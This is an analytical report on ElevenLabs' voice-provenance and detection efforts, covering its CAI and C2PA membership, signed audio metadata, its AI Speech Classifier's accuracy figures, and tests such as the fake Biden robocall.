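# ElevenLabs and the Content Authenticity Initiative: Provenance Labels and Detection for AI Voices

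## What ElevenLabs joined and what it promised

ElevenLabs makes software that generates speech. Mati Staniszewski, its chief executive, started the company with a co-founder in April 2022, and by January 2023 it had more than a million users, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Customers use the software to voice audiobooks, news articles and video-game characters, and some people who have lost their voices use it to speak. In 2024 ElevenLabs announced that it belonged to the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), a group led by the software company Adobe that promotes labels showing where digital media came from. It also announced that it was putting such labels into the audio it generates.

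The case for labelling rests largely on voice cloning, which lets a user upload a recording of someone speaking and then hear any typed text in that voice. It can also produce a voice deepfake, meaning synthetic speech that passes for a real person in order to deceive. In January 2024 ElevenLabs banned an account over a fake robocall in President Joe Biden's voice, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*. Fraud is another concern, and in an April 2026 letter to Staniszewski, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked what ElevenLabs was doing to keep scammers from misusing its tools.

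### The CAI and C2PA

People often confuse the CAI with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe also co-founded. C2PA writes a technical standard. Its stated mission is to develop specifications that let publishers, creators and consumers trace the origin of media (C2PA, 2025). The standard defines a manifest, which is a signed record of how the content was made and which tool produced it. The manifest is usually stored in the file. Users see this information under the name Content Credentials.

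Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019, two years before C2PA first published its standard, to foster trust and transparency online. The CAI now promotes use of the standard by recruiting members and giving away open-source software for creating, verifying and displaying Content Credentials. In its 2023 post *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, the CAI credited C2PA with "honing the blueprint" and itself with building a community "to put the standard to work". The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, divides the roles the same way.

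Joining the CAI commits a company to very little. Membership is free and open to anyone, including individuals. Under the six terms on the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Membership* page, members get early access to CAI materials and may attend quarterly meetings. They agree to follow a code of conduct and accept that nothing they disclose to the group is confidential. The CAI may use a member's name and logo to identify it as a member, and the member may use the CAI's to promote its membership. None of the terms requires a company to label its content, adopt the C2PA standard or report on its progress. The CAI had more than 3,700 members in October 2024, according to Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024), so membership is better evidence that a company supports the cause than that it has done any engineering work.

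C2PA membership involves more. Under the C2PA charter, general members may take part in every working group that drafts the standard, while contributor members may join only the groups that the steering committee assigns to them. Only steering members can sit on that committee, which governs the project. C2PA's *Membership* page lists "Eleven Labs Inc" as a general member, a tier below the steering members Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Being a general member does not mean that a company uses the standard in its own products.

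### Three ways to recognise generated audio

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the sound, just as a photograph's file can hold the date and the camera model. C2PA metadata carries a cryptographic signature, so software can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. But the metadata is separate from the sound, so a person who re-records a clip, or saves it with a program that drops the metadata, ends up with the same voice and no label.

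A watermark is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the audio itself, which people cannot hear but a matching detector can find. ElevenLabs describes SynthID, the Google DeepMind watermark it began using in 2026, in this way. The pattern can survive even if the metadata is lost. It helps only with clips that the generator marked, and only for people who have the detector.

A classifier is a statistical model that has learned the traces a generator tends to leave in its output. It estimates from the sound alone how likely it is that a clip came from that generator. Because it needs no mark, it can examine old clips or clips from a company that labels nothing. But it can miss synthetic speech or flag a real person's voice as synthetic.

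The differences matter for phone fraud because someone who answers a call hears a voice but never receives a file, so signed metadata cannot warn them. ElevenLabs' *In focus*, a post about a conference in London, appeared by the end of April 2024. In it, the company's head of AI safety wrote that classifiers were no "panacea" and endorsed C2PA, partly because it could let services such as Instagram and Facebook label AI-generated content.

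### From the first classifier to the Tech Accord

The company's earliest public measure was the AI Speech Classifier, launched in June 2023. Anyone could upload a clip and get an estimate of whether it contained audio from ElevenLabs. In the launch post, ElevenLabs said the tool became less accurate as audio was processed further, and that much of the speech from other companies' models and open-source ones remained undetected. It hoped to extend the tool to those generators later. At launch, a negative result meant at most that a clip probably did not come from ElevenLabs, and could not show that the speaker was human.

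Early in 2024 ElevenLabs published a post on its preparations for that year's elections. The new measure was "no-go voices", which was meant to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial races, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. The company also said it could trace any clip made on its platform to the account that made it, and it pointed readers to the classifier. It did not mention the CAI, C2PA or metadata.

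On 16 February 2024 a group of technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections at the Munich Security Conference. Good Morning America (2024) listed ElevenLabs among the first 20 signatories, and the total later rose to 27. The accord covers AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists eight commitments:

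- develop and use technology that reduces the risk from such content
- assess AI models for that risk
- try to detect the content on their own platforms
- respond to it appropriately
- build resilience across the industry
- tell the public what they are doing
- keep working with civil society groups and academics
- support public awareness and media literacy

The accord was voluntary, and signatories promised only "reasonable precautions", as PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). It also left companies free to choose their technology. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, gave classifiers, watermarking and signed metadata as examples of what a company might develop under the first commitment. ElevenLabs already had one of these, a classifier, when it signed.

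Outsiders had few ways to check the results. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May 2024 and published their replies, including one from ElevenLabs, in August. He criticized the companies as a group for a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down*, 2024).

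The Brennan Center found in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that ElevenLabs was one of only six companies that answered all three requests for progress reports. The center judged that ElevenLabs had met six of the eight commitments. It rated transparency as partly met, because ElevenLabs had not addressed publishing its removals of deceptive election content or giving the public updates on provenance research. It rated public awareness as not met. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the center accepted each company's own account and kept the best of the three ratings for each commitment. It also noted that the accord gave independent groups no way to audit the companies.

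### The update of 29 October 2024

ElevenLabs made its fullest set of promises on 29 October, a week before the US election, in *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024). The date comes from an email published by the Brennan Center (2025), in which Alex Haskell of ElevenLabs' global affairs team called the post "our October 29th update". Much of the post concerns rules and enforcement, including a ban on political campaigning with the company's tools and a no-go list that had grown to hundreds of politicians and celebrities. The passage on provenance makes five claims that an outsider could check: that ElevenLabs was part of the CAI, that it offered a public classifier, that it supported outside detection companies and researchers, that it was embedding signed metadata in its audio, and that social media platforms could use this metadata to recognise the audio as AI-generated.

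ElevenLabs' membership is the easiest claim to accept, although no joining date is on record. It had joined the CAI by August 2024 at the latest. In its spring 2024 conference post, it spoke of "supporting initiatives like" the CAI, which falls short of claiming to belong. By August it was telling Senator Warner that it was a member of both the CAI and C2PA, according to the Brennan Center's summary of its reply, so the October update was not the first announcement. Adobe's anniversary post that October listed eight organisations that had taken up Content Credentials during the year, but did not name ElevenLabs. The CAI did not name it either in the highlights of a later milestone post, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025).

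The update also doesn't clearly distinguish the two organisations. ElevenLabs credited the CAI with uniting companies "to develop standards for provenance", which is C2PA's job. A reader could easily conclude that ElevenLabs had committed to a technical standard by joining the CAI.

The classifier had been public for 16 months, so that claim was true when ElevenLabs made it, though this doesn't show how well the tool works.

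ElevenLabs supported outside detectors mainly through Reality Defender, a cybersecurity company that sells deepfake detection to governments and large businesses. The two companies announced their partnership on 18 July 2024. ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender access to its data and models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024). Detectors learn from examples, and this access lets a detection company study the generator's output directly instead of collecting clips after someone has misused them. The press release, which the AI Foundation reposted as *ElevenLabs and Reality Defender Partner on AI Safety Initiative* (2024), promised "unparalleled protection" but gave no test results. ElevenLabs still listed the partnership in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), also without figures.

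ElevenLabs said much less about its academic work. It mentioned involvement in "research initiatives at UC Berkeley's School of Information" on detecting AI content. It named no project or researcher, did not say whether it had supplied money, audio or access to its models, and pointed to no published result. An outsider cannot check this part of the claim as it stands.

The promise about social media depended on other companies. ElevenLabs wrote that its metadata "ensures" that distribution channels using the CAI's tools "can recognize our audio as AI-generated". That requires the metadata to survive the upload and the platform to check audio for it. Some large platforms had described their practices weeks earlier in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). LinkedIn was showing a Content Credentials icon on images and videos. Meta was labelling images from other companies' generators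 when it detected shared industry signals, but said it relied on users to disclose AI use in realistic-sounding audio. Google was still exploring how to bring Content Credentials into Search and YouTube. None of the three described reading C2PA metadata in audio files, so "ensures" was too strong in October 2024.

The signed metadata was the one new technical commitment in the passage. In its contribution to the September progress report, ElevenLabs had said only that it supported the "widespread adoption" of provenance standards as a member of the two groups. By 29 October it said it was "implementing" the C2PA standard by "embedding cryptographically-signed metadata into the audio generated on our platform". That could describe a finished system or one that engineers had just begun to build. ElevenLabs gave no start date and did not say which products or file formats it meant. The format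 matters because C2PA has added support for formats gradually. WAV, common in professional audio, came with version 1.3 of the standard in 2023, and Ogg Vorbis, a compressed format, only with version 2.3. In March 2025 Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs had given almost the same sentence to researchers surveying voice-cloning companies, with "implementing" still in the present tense. Anyone could check by generating a clip in a supported format, downloading it and looking for the manifest with the CAI's free tools, which can read Content Credentials.

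## Whether signed metadata reached the audio files

By December 2025, developers could ask ElevenLabs to sign the music it generated, according to the company's documentation. Its reference page for speech, the product that matters most for voice deepfakes, listed no such option in March 2026. ElevenLabs may still sign speech automatically, but these documents do not show that all of its audio carries a manifest.

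### How a manifest is made and checked

The company's software builds the manifest at about the time it finishes the audio file. It works in five steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, which the C2PA standard calls assertions. One of them lists actions, such as the creation of the clip, and can name the software responsible.
2. It marks the clip as AI-generated. The usual marker is a standard code for the type of source, which sits in the list of actions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) also describes a separate assertion for disclosing the use of AI.
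3. It calculates a hash of the file, a short string that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the audio data. The calculation skips the space set aside for the manifest itself.
4. It bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company's name.
5. It stores the result in the file. In an MP3, the manifest goes into the ID3 tag, which also holds details such as the title and artist. A WAV file consists of labelled blocks called chunks, and the manifest gets a chunk of its own.

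C2PA explains how a manifest can also mark the part of a recording that AI changed and record the prompt and reference files behind a generation. Companies can include much less detail. Deepdub, which makes AI-dubbed video and audio, leaves account identifiers and model versions out of its files, according to its *Content Credentials* documentation.

To check a file, a verifier recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks up the signer. If everything matches, the signer made the statements in the manifest and nobody has changed the file since, but the statements could still be false. C2PA's technical specification bases trust on the signer's identity, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the system does not look for signs of a deepfake or check facts. A valid ElevenLabs manifest that marks a clip as AI-generated would still be strong evidence,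 since the company has little reason to claim a real person's recording as its own output.

A verifier can also find a correct signature from a signer it does not recognise. Deepdub signs with its own certificate, which is not yet on C2PA's public trust list, so other companies' tools can read Deepdub's manifests but report the signer as untrusted. The list matters because anyone can create a certificate with a familiar company's name on it.

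If the hash no longer matches, the file has changed since signing. The failed check doesn't show whether someone replaced a sentence or an app only trimmed the silence at the end.

A missing manifest does not show that a voice is real. Most recordings of real people have no manifest, but neither do clips from generators that do not sign their output, or signed clips that have lost their metadata. A verifier cannot tell these cases apart.

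### What happens to a signed clip

If ElevenLabs signs a clip of cloned speech and a user downloads it as an MP3, a verifier that trusts ElevenLabs' certificate would show a valid manifest, the company's name and the marker for AI-generated content. Renaming the file or copying it to another computer would not affect the result, because neither changes the file's contents.

The user then sends the clip through an app that compresses the audio again. The app decodes the MP3 and writes a new file, usually without the manifest, so a verifier finds nothing. Deepdub warns customers that its files lose their manifests whenever another tool re-encodes them, and even when a tool moves the same audio into a different type of file. An app that supports C2PA could sign a new manifest that refers to the old one, but someone who wants to deceive people can use an app that doesn't.

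If the user plays the clip to someone over the phone, only the sound gets through, so the listener has no manifest to check. Recording the call creates a new file without the original manifest. If the listener's phone signed its recordings, the signature could show that the phone had recorded the call, but not that the voice on the other end was human.

Software can also send speech into a call without making an MP3. ElevenLabs' *Create speech*, the reference page for its text-to-speech service, lists μ-law, a telephone format with 8,000 samples per second. According to the page, developers often use this format with Twilio, a company that connects software to phone lines. The service also offers raw audio, a bare sequence of sound samples. Neither format has a standard place for a manifest. Deepdub gives this as its reason for not signing speech from its own developer service, whose formats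 are "streamed and often headerless, with nowhere to put a manifest".

Signed metadata is more useful when the original file reaches someone who will check it, such as a broadcaster receiving a dubbed programme or a journalist receiving a recording from a source.

### The company's statements and its documentation

In October 2024, ElevenLabs wrote that it was "embedding" signed metadata in audio from its platform. A year later, its Japanese subsidiary made an announcement that sounded as if this work was only starting. Otaku Mantra, an entertainment news site, reported that the company was "now officially adopting C2PA", that the rollout would start in November 2025, and that all audio generated through ElevenLabs would include Content Credentials.

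That report cites a release on PR Times, a Japanese press-release service, but it is unreliable on the technology. It describes the AI Speech Classifier as a tool that puts watermarks into clips, when the classifier only analyses them. A second report, Outlook Respawn's *ElevenLabs Brings New Tech to Protect Japan’s Anime Voices* (2025), gives no start date and does not clearly distinguish C2PA from VoiceCAPTCHA, the company's check that people cloning a voice are its real owners. So the November date and the promise to cover all audio both depend on one second-hand account.

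Even if the date is right, ElevenLabs could have signed some files earlier, perhaps starting with one product in 2024 and planning to add the rest in 2025. It is less likely that the company was already signing everything in October 2024, because it would then have had little left to roll out.

Later in 2025, ElevenLabs Japan announced a partnership with 81 Produce, a talent agency that represents more than 400 voice actors. The agency would register actors' voices as needed, and ElevenLabs would use them to dub authorised productions in up to 29 languages. The joint release, translated in *Voice Talent Agency 81PRODUCE and Voice AI Firm ElevenLabs Japan Form Business Partnership*, lists "C2PA compliance" among the technologies that protect the actors' voices, but it does not identify any product or file format that carries signed metadata.

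The release also makes C2PA sound more protective than it is. Pineda's *81Produce Agency, AI Company ElevenLabs Partner on AI Dubs* reports that ElevenLabs claimed its voice check, watermark and C2PA compliance would help the agency to "detect and halt" unauthorised use. A manifest could help a client confirm that a dub came from ElevenLabs, but it could not stop someone from cloning an actor's voice with another company's software, and the resulting clip would carry no ElevenLabs manifest.

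ElevenLabs' technical documents are better evidence than these announcements because developers rely on them to write working software. The December 2025 changelog lists a new setting, "sign_with_c2pa", for two ways of generating music and for stem separation, which splits a song into parts such as vocals and drums. It also lists updates to streamed music and text to speech, but no signing option for either.

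By June 2026, ElevenLabs' *Compose music* reference page listed the signing setting as off by default and available only for MP3 files. The company has since added newer music models to the page but has not changed the default or the MP3 limit. A developer who does not request a signature therefore gets an unsigned song. This contradicts the promise, as Otaku Mantra reported it, that all generated audio would carry Content Credentials.

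The standard also covers WAV, so the limit to MP3 is ElevenLabs's choice. DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, has a *Media Signing Library* that supports WAV, FLAC and MP4 audio as well as MP3.

The documents contain less about speech. The March 2026 version of the ElevenLabs text-to-speech page lists 28 output formats, seven of them MP3, and no setting for C2PA. But a company can sign files without offering a setting, as Deepdub does automatically with its finished dubs. ElevenLabs might do the same with some speech, or sign clips downloaded from its website but not audio from its developer service. It cannot embed a manifest in the raw and telephone formats on that page, however, so "all audio" could not have been literally true of speech either.

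In June 2026, Fletcher again referred to C2PA in the present tense, listing its credentials among ElevenLabs' existing tools in the company's post about its new watermark, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*. The statement is true because of the music option, but Fletcher did not say which other products had credentials. He was much more specific about the watermark, which would start with text to speech for free users and then spread to all generated audio.

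The documents show that ElevenLabs had built C2PA signing by the end of 2025 and offered it for some music, but they do not show that it signed speech. That is a large gap in the evidence for a company known mainly for its voices, and ElevenLabs could fill it by publishing a list of the products and formats it signs.

Two competitors have been more specific, though neither promises complete coverage. Deepdub says it signs only finished dubs and delivers a file unsigned if signing fails. Resemble AI, another voice-generation company, announced that it had become an approved C2PA issuer (*C2PA content credentials in watermark detection*, 2026). It reported adding signing to its watermarking tool the following month (*C2PA signing and SynthID detection*, 2026).

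### Whether platforms can recognise the audio

ElevenLabs wrote in 2024 that social media platforms could recognise its audio from the metadata, but it named no platform that did so. Users benefit only if a platform that recognises the audio also shows them a label.

Platforms have since become more involved in C2PA. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had moved up from general member to its steering committee, and credited the company with "deep Content Credentials implementation experience". This is good evidence that a major platform supports the standard, but it doesn't show that TikTok or any other platform labels an ElevenLabs MP3.

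Synthetic voices usually reach video platforms as part of a video. Someone might put a cloned voice over a photograph of a politician, export the result from an editing app and upload it, so the platform never receives the original MP3. Unless the editing app carries the credentials over, the platform won't find a manifest from ElevenLabs, even if it checks every upload.

Editing software that supports C2PA could avoid this by signing the video and marking its soundtrack as synthetic, but a person making a deepfake has no reason to choose such software. Deepdub similarly classifies its dubs as partly AI-modified, because the dialogue is synthetic and the picture is not.

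People can also check some files themselves. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* links to a page that checks supported images and audio files for signs that they came from OpenAI's tools, and Resemble AI's detector displays any Content Credentials it finds. But a listener must already be suspicious and have a copy of the file, whereas ElevenLabs suggested in its claim that platforms would check files for listeners.

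### The legal duty to mark AI audio

ElevenLabs made its 2024 promise voluntarily, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output there, so it covers ElevenLabs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

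There are exceptions, including one for standard editing and a narrow one for some business uses. Companies also have until 2 February 2027 before the rules on making watermark detection work across different systems apply, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Article 50 does not require C2PA by name. The European Commission says marks must be "effective, reliable, robust and interoperable". Signed metadata suits interoperability because any company can build software to read it, but it is hard to call robust because ordinary re-encoding removes it. This helps explain why ElevenLabs presented its watermark as an addition to C2PA. Fletcher mentioned the growing number of marking laws in the same post.

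The Act separately requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to tell the audience clearly when they publish a deepfake. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to do this. Personal, non-professional use falls outside the Act.

California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on the provider rather than the customer, according to *What does the EU AI Act Article 50 mean*, a help page from the AI video company Synthesia. Synthesia says it complies by marking its content in a machine-readable way and providing the required disclosure tools.

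Companies can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with Article 50. ElevenLabs was not on the list of signatories that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Resemble AI, Synthesia, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

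## How well the AI Speech Classifier identifies ElevenLabs audio

The AI Speech Classifier can examine a clip that has no signed metadata because it looks for traces that ElevenLabs' own models leave in the sound. ElevenLabs did not say in its launch post what those traces are.

The current tool page, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*, requires no login. A user uploads a clip and gets back the probability that ElevenLabs' technology generated it. If the clip looks AI-generated, the page also shows the closest matching voices in the company's library. The tool uses only the first minute, so if a recording opened with a minute of real speech and then switched to a cloned voice, the score would reflect only the real speech. To check the later section, the user would have to cut it out and upload it separately.

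The classifier's score covers only ElevenLabs audio, so the tool is not a general deepfake detector. ElevenLabs acknowledged this limit in its launch post, but NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* reports that the company's website at one time claimed the tool also detected other providers' audio. NPR added that independent research had shown poor results.

### What the accuracy figures mean

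In 2023 ElevenLabs reported that the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio and over 90% accurate on clips that had been compressed with a codec or had reverb (simulated room echo) added. Adding other audio tracks would also affect the result.

The current documentation instead reports precision, the share of flagged clips that came from ElevenLabs, and recall, the share of ElevenLabs clips that the tool flags. ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier* and *Audio detector* pages both give 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files. Neither page gives a figure for modified audio, although most clips that people share have been processed in some way.

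The 99% and 80% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is accuracy and the second is recall. Accuracy is the share of all clips that a tool gets right, including those that ElevenLabs did not make, so it depends heavily on the mix of clips. If only 1 clip in 100 came from ElevenLabs, a tool that never flagged anything would have 99% accuracy and zero recall. On an even mix, the newer figures work out at about 90% accuracy, which would be a real drop if the 2023 test also used an even mix. ElevenLabs has not described either test set, so it is unclear from these figures alone whether performance declined.

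An outside experiment gives some reason to suspect a decline. In *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*, Barrington, Barua and colleagues (2023) tested the classifier on 50 real clips and 50 from ElevenLabs, all with added noise and varying degrees of compression. The classifier got all 100 right, while the researchers' own detector averaged 95.8% on audio treated the same way. The team worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and its listed funders did not include ElevenLabs.

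If the classifier caught 80% of such clips, it would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of catching all 50. So in 2023 it did much better on these clips than expected from the current recall figure, even though the researchers had degraded the audio. One likely reason is that the newer figure covers more models and voices. The Berkeley team's ElevenLabs collection was scripted English sentences in about a dozen voices, all made with the company's early technology.

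Barrington and colleagues also found that the classifier misclassified synthetic speech from Uberduck, another commercial service, and from WaveFake, a research collection of generated clips. That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know whether a voice is real, although ElevenLabs designed the tool only to identify audio from its own service.

### How often a flag would be wrong

At 80% recall, the classifier misses 200 of every 1,000 unmodified ElevenLabs clips. Calculating how often it wrongly flags other clips requires an assumption about what share of the tested clips came from ElevenLabs, because precision also depends on that share.

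If ElevenLabs measured its 99% precision on 1,000 of its own clips and 1,000 others, the tool would have correctly flagged 800 of the company's clips. For 99% of all flags to be correct, it would also have wrongly flagged about 8 of the other clips, a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 clips with different mixes of ElevenLabs and other audio.

| Share of clips from ElevenLabs | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
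|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,000 | 40 | 99% |
| 10% | 800 | 73 | 92% |
| 1% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 81 | 9% |

If 1 in 100 clips comes from ElevenLabs, about half of the classifier's flags are wrong. Its error rate on other clips is the same as before, but those clips now outnumber ElevenLabs clips 99 to 1. A platform that screened every upload might face a mix like this.

The even mix is only an assumption. If 1 in 10 clips in the company's test set had instead been ElevenLabs audio, the same precision would imply a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. About nine in ten flags would then be correct even in a collection where only 1 clip in 100 came from ElevenLabs. The company could remove this uncertainty by publishing the false-positive rate and the score at which it flags a clip.

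A journalist checking one suspicious clip, unlike a platform, might think there is an even chance that it came from ElevenLabs. Under the first assumption, a flag would raise that chance to 99%, but no flag would lower it only to about 17%. Both figures apply only to an unmodified file from a model that the classifier covers.

### Newer voice models

The classifier probably still can't reliably identify audio from ElevenLabs' Eleven v3 model. In 2025 ElevenLabs warned on the tool's page that the classifier did "not reliably classify" v3 audio. That warning is no longer on the page, but ElevenLabs says on a 2026 help page that the classifier "only works with content generated by older ElevenLabs TTS [text-to-speech] models". The help page does not list those models.

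The same is probably true of Eleven v4, which the company launched on 28 September 2026. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes it as having an "entirely new architecture" and more consistent voice cloning. A classifier trained on the traces of older models might still detect some v4 speech by chance, but ElevenLabs' pages on the classifier do not mention v4 or give a recall figure for it.

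This also makes the 80% recall figure misleading. The documentation applies it to "audio files generated with ElevenLabs" without excluding any model, so someone who reads only that page could trust a low score for a v3 or v4 clip. The Audio Detector checks for a watermark before falling back on the classifier, so it can help with newer audio only if ElevenLabs watermarked the clip. A v3 clip from 2025 has no watermark, and the classifier does not reliably recognise v3 audio.

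### The fake Biden robocall

In January 2024, ElevenLabs banned an account over a robocall that urged Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call also works as a real-world test of the classifier because its creator, a magician named Paul Carpenter, later confirmed that he had made it with ElevenLabs.

Reporting for Bloomberg News, Murphy and colleagues got a copy of the recording from the state attorney general's office and uploaded it to the classifier. The tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had almost certainly produced the recording. Its researchers had removed background noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second segments and compared the audio with samples from more than 100 speech generators. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned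 version through the classifier, the score rose to 84%.

In March, PolitiFact repeated the test with a copy of the call that it got from the attorney general. The score was again 2%, which the tool labelled "very unlikely" (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*). By then the classifier had been public for nine months and the source of the call was well known.

A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said the classifier could not detect the company's audio without the raw file. Pindrop's founder, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, agreed and said the only files available at first were recordings of the phone call. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, told PolitiFact that compression and other factors can destroy the features that detectors rely on. Tuquero considered the low score unexplained and did not know whether Pindrop had started from the same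 file.

The phone line is a plausible cause, because traditional telephone audio cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz and any traces higher up would be lost. The forum moderator's explanation is too strict, since the Berkeley clips were not raw files either and the classifier recognised every one. Pindrop's version came from a recording of the call and still scored 84%, so some traces had survived. But it took a specialist company to bring them out, and a voter who received the call could not have done the same.

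Murphy and colleagues also reported that Lyu ran a copy through the classifier and concluded that the call was probably made with ElevenLabs' software. They did not give his score or say whether anyone had cleaned his copy. Still, people who checked the same call reached different conclusions.

The classifier also gave a score of 2% to a real phone call from Biden. The German broadcaster DW uploaded part of the call while investigating a video, viewed more than 8.1 million times, that seemed to show the classifier rating the same part as "very likely" to be AI-generated. DW found that the video was fabricated. Because the classifier gave a real Biden call and a fake one the same score, a low score for a phone recording is almost no help in judging whether the voice is real. The fabricated video also used the tool's reputation to cast doubt on a genuine recording.

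### Other detectors and the needs of fact-checkers

Tuquero put the robocall through three other free tools, and two failed to identify it as AI-generated. AI or Not rated it "likely human", which its chief executive blamed on noise in the recording. The tool from PlayHT, another voice-generation company, returned an error. The University at Buffalo's DeepFake-O-Meter gave a 69.7% likelihood that the audio was AI-generated.

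NPR ran a larger comparison but did not test ElevenLabs' classifier. It submitted 84 short clips to three general detectors. About half the clips were real speech from three NPR reporters, and the rest were clones of the same reporters' voices. Pindrop's tool got all but three clips right, while AI or Not got about half of them wrong. PlayHT made the clones, so the results don't measure how well the detectors identify ElevenLabs audio.

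The results for the third detector, AI Voice Detector, depended heavily on the cut-off scores the company used. The detector got 20 clips wrong when the company counted any score of 60% or more as AI-generated. The company then changed its rules to treat scores between 20% and 80% as inconclusive. That left five wrong answers and 32 clips with no verdict, although most of the underlying scores had not changed.

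General detectors have improved since then. Thompson tested several for the New York Times in early 2026 (*These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*) and found that they handled fake audio better than fake video. Two of the seven that could check audio, Sensity and Resemble AI, recognised synthetic voices and music even after heavy alteration. Some of the newest systems do very well on benchmark clips. For example, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports a recall of 99.99% on more than 72,000 clips from the speech generator CosyVoice and 94.96% on clips from BigVGAN.

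The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) tested detectors on audio from generators unknown to the entrants, with both ordinary and malicious changes to the sound. Detectors performed significantly worse on "laundered" clips, which had been deliberately processed to hide their synthetic origin.

Journalists can also struggle to choose between tools. In August 2025, DW's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* compared three free detectors on ten samples. Two of them gave a single verdict, and the better one, Deepfake Total, got seven right. The third, DeepFake-O-Meter, offered six audio models, and their scores for the same clip sometimes ranged from 0.1% to 99%. The 69.7% score that PolitiFact got from an earlier version of DeepFake-O-Meter is therefore weak evidence that the tool would have caught other robocalls.

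In its 2026 post on elections, ElevenLabs said it would train partners of Comprova, a fact-checking coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations, to use its AI Speech Classifier alongside other detection tools. The post includes no results from this work.

Evidence on detectors in general suggests that such training needs to cover the tool's limits. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a service that connects fact-checkers with deepfake experts. Drawing on its cases, anlen and Wojciak report in *TRIED* that detectors work best on high-quality files close to the original, but fact-checkers often receive clips that social media and messaging apps have compressed. Loud music complicated the analysis of a recording said to feature Georgia's president, and detectors could not reach a conclusion about a suspected walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war. Fact-checkers also often told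 WITNESS that confidence scores were hard to interpret.

A 2% score from ElevenLabs' tool looks like a 98% chance that the clip wasn't made with the company's software, but the robocall got that score twice. Fact-checkers can treat a high score as a strong lead, especially if they have the original file. They should treat a low score as inconclusive unless they know that the clip is unmodified and that any ElevenLabs model used to make it would have been an older one.

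### Operation Undercut

The classifier seems to have helped investigators trace a Russian influence campaign. Recorded Future's *“Operation Undercut” Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA’s Influence Operations* (2024) attributes the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that US authorities accuse of running an earlier operation. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, believes the campaign began by December 2023 and mainly aimed to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

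The investigators found 1,190 videos with 233 unique transcripts in a sample of 400 social media accounts. Some videos had human narrators, but many used AI-generated voiceovers in languages including English, German, French and Polish. The investigators concluded that the operators were probably using several commercial voice services, including ElevenLabs.

Recorded Future published little evidence for naming ElevenLabs. It links to the AI Speech Classifier where it names the company, which implies that its investigators used the tool, but it does not publish any scores or say how many videos they checked. The AI Report, a newsletter, wrote that the investigators had probably uploaded clips and got a match, but this was the newsletter's own inference. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the tool flagged most of the synthetic voiceovers or only a handful.

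If there was a match, it is still useful evidence, because it would point investigators to a company that can search its own records for the account behind the clip. Social media videos have usually been compressed, which makes the classifier more likely to miss ElevenLabs audio, so a low score on other videos would not rule the company out.

But a match doesn't mean the tool prevented any harm. The classifier works only once someone has a clip to upload, and these videos were already online. It identifies the company whose software made a voice, not the customer who used it. ElevenLabs would still have to find and close the account, and the operators could then switch to another service they were probably already using.

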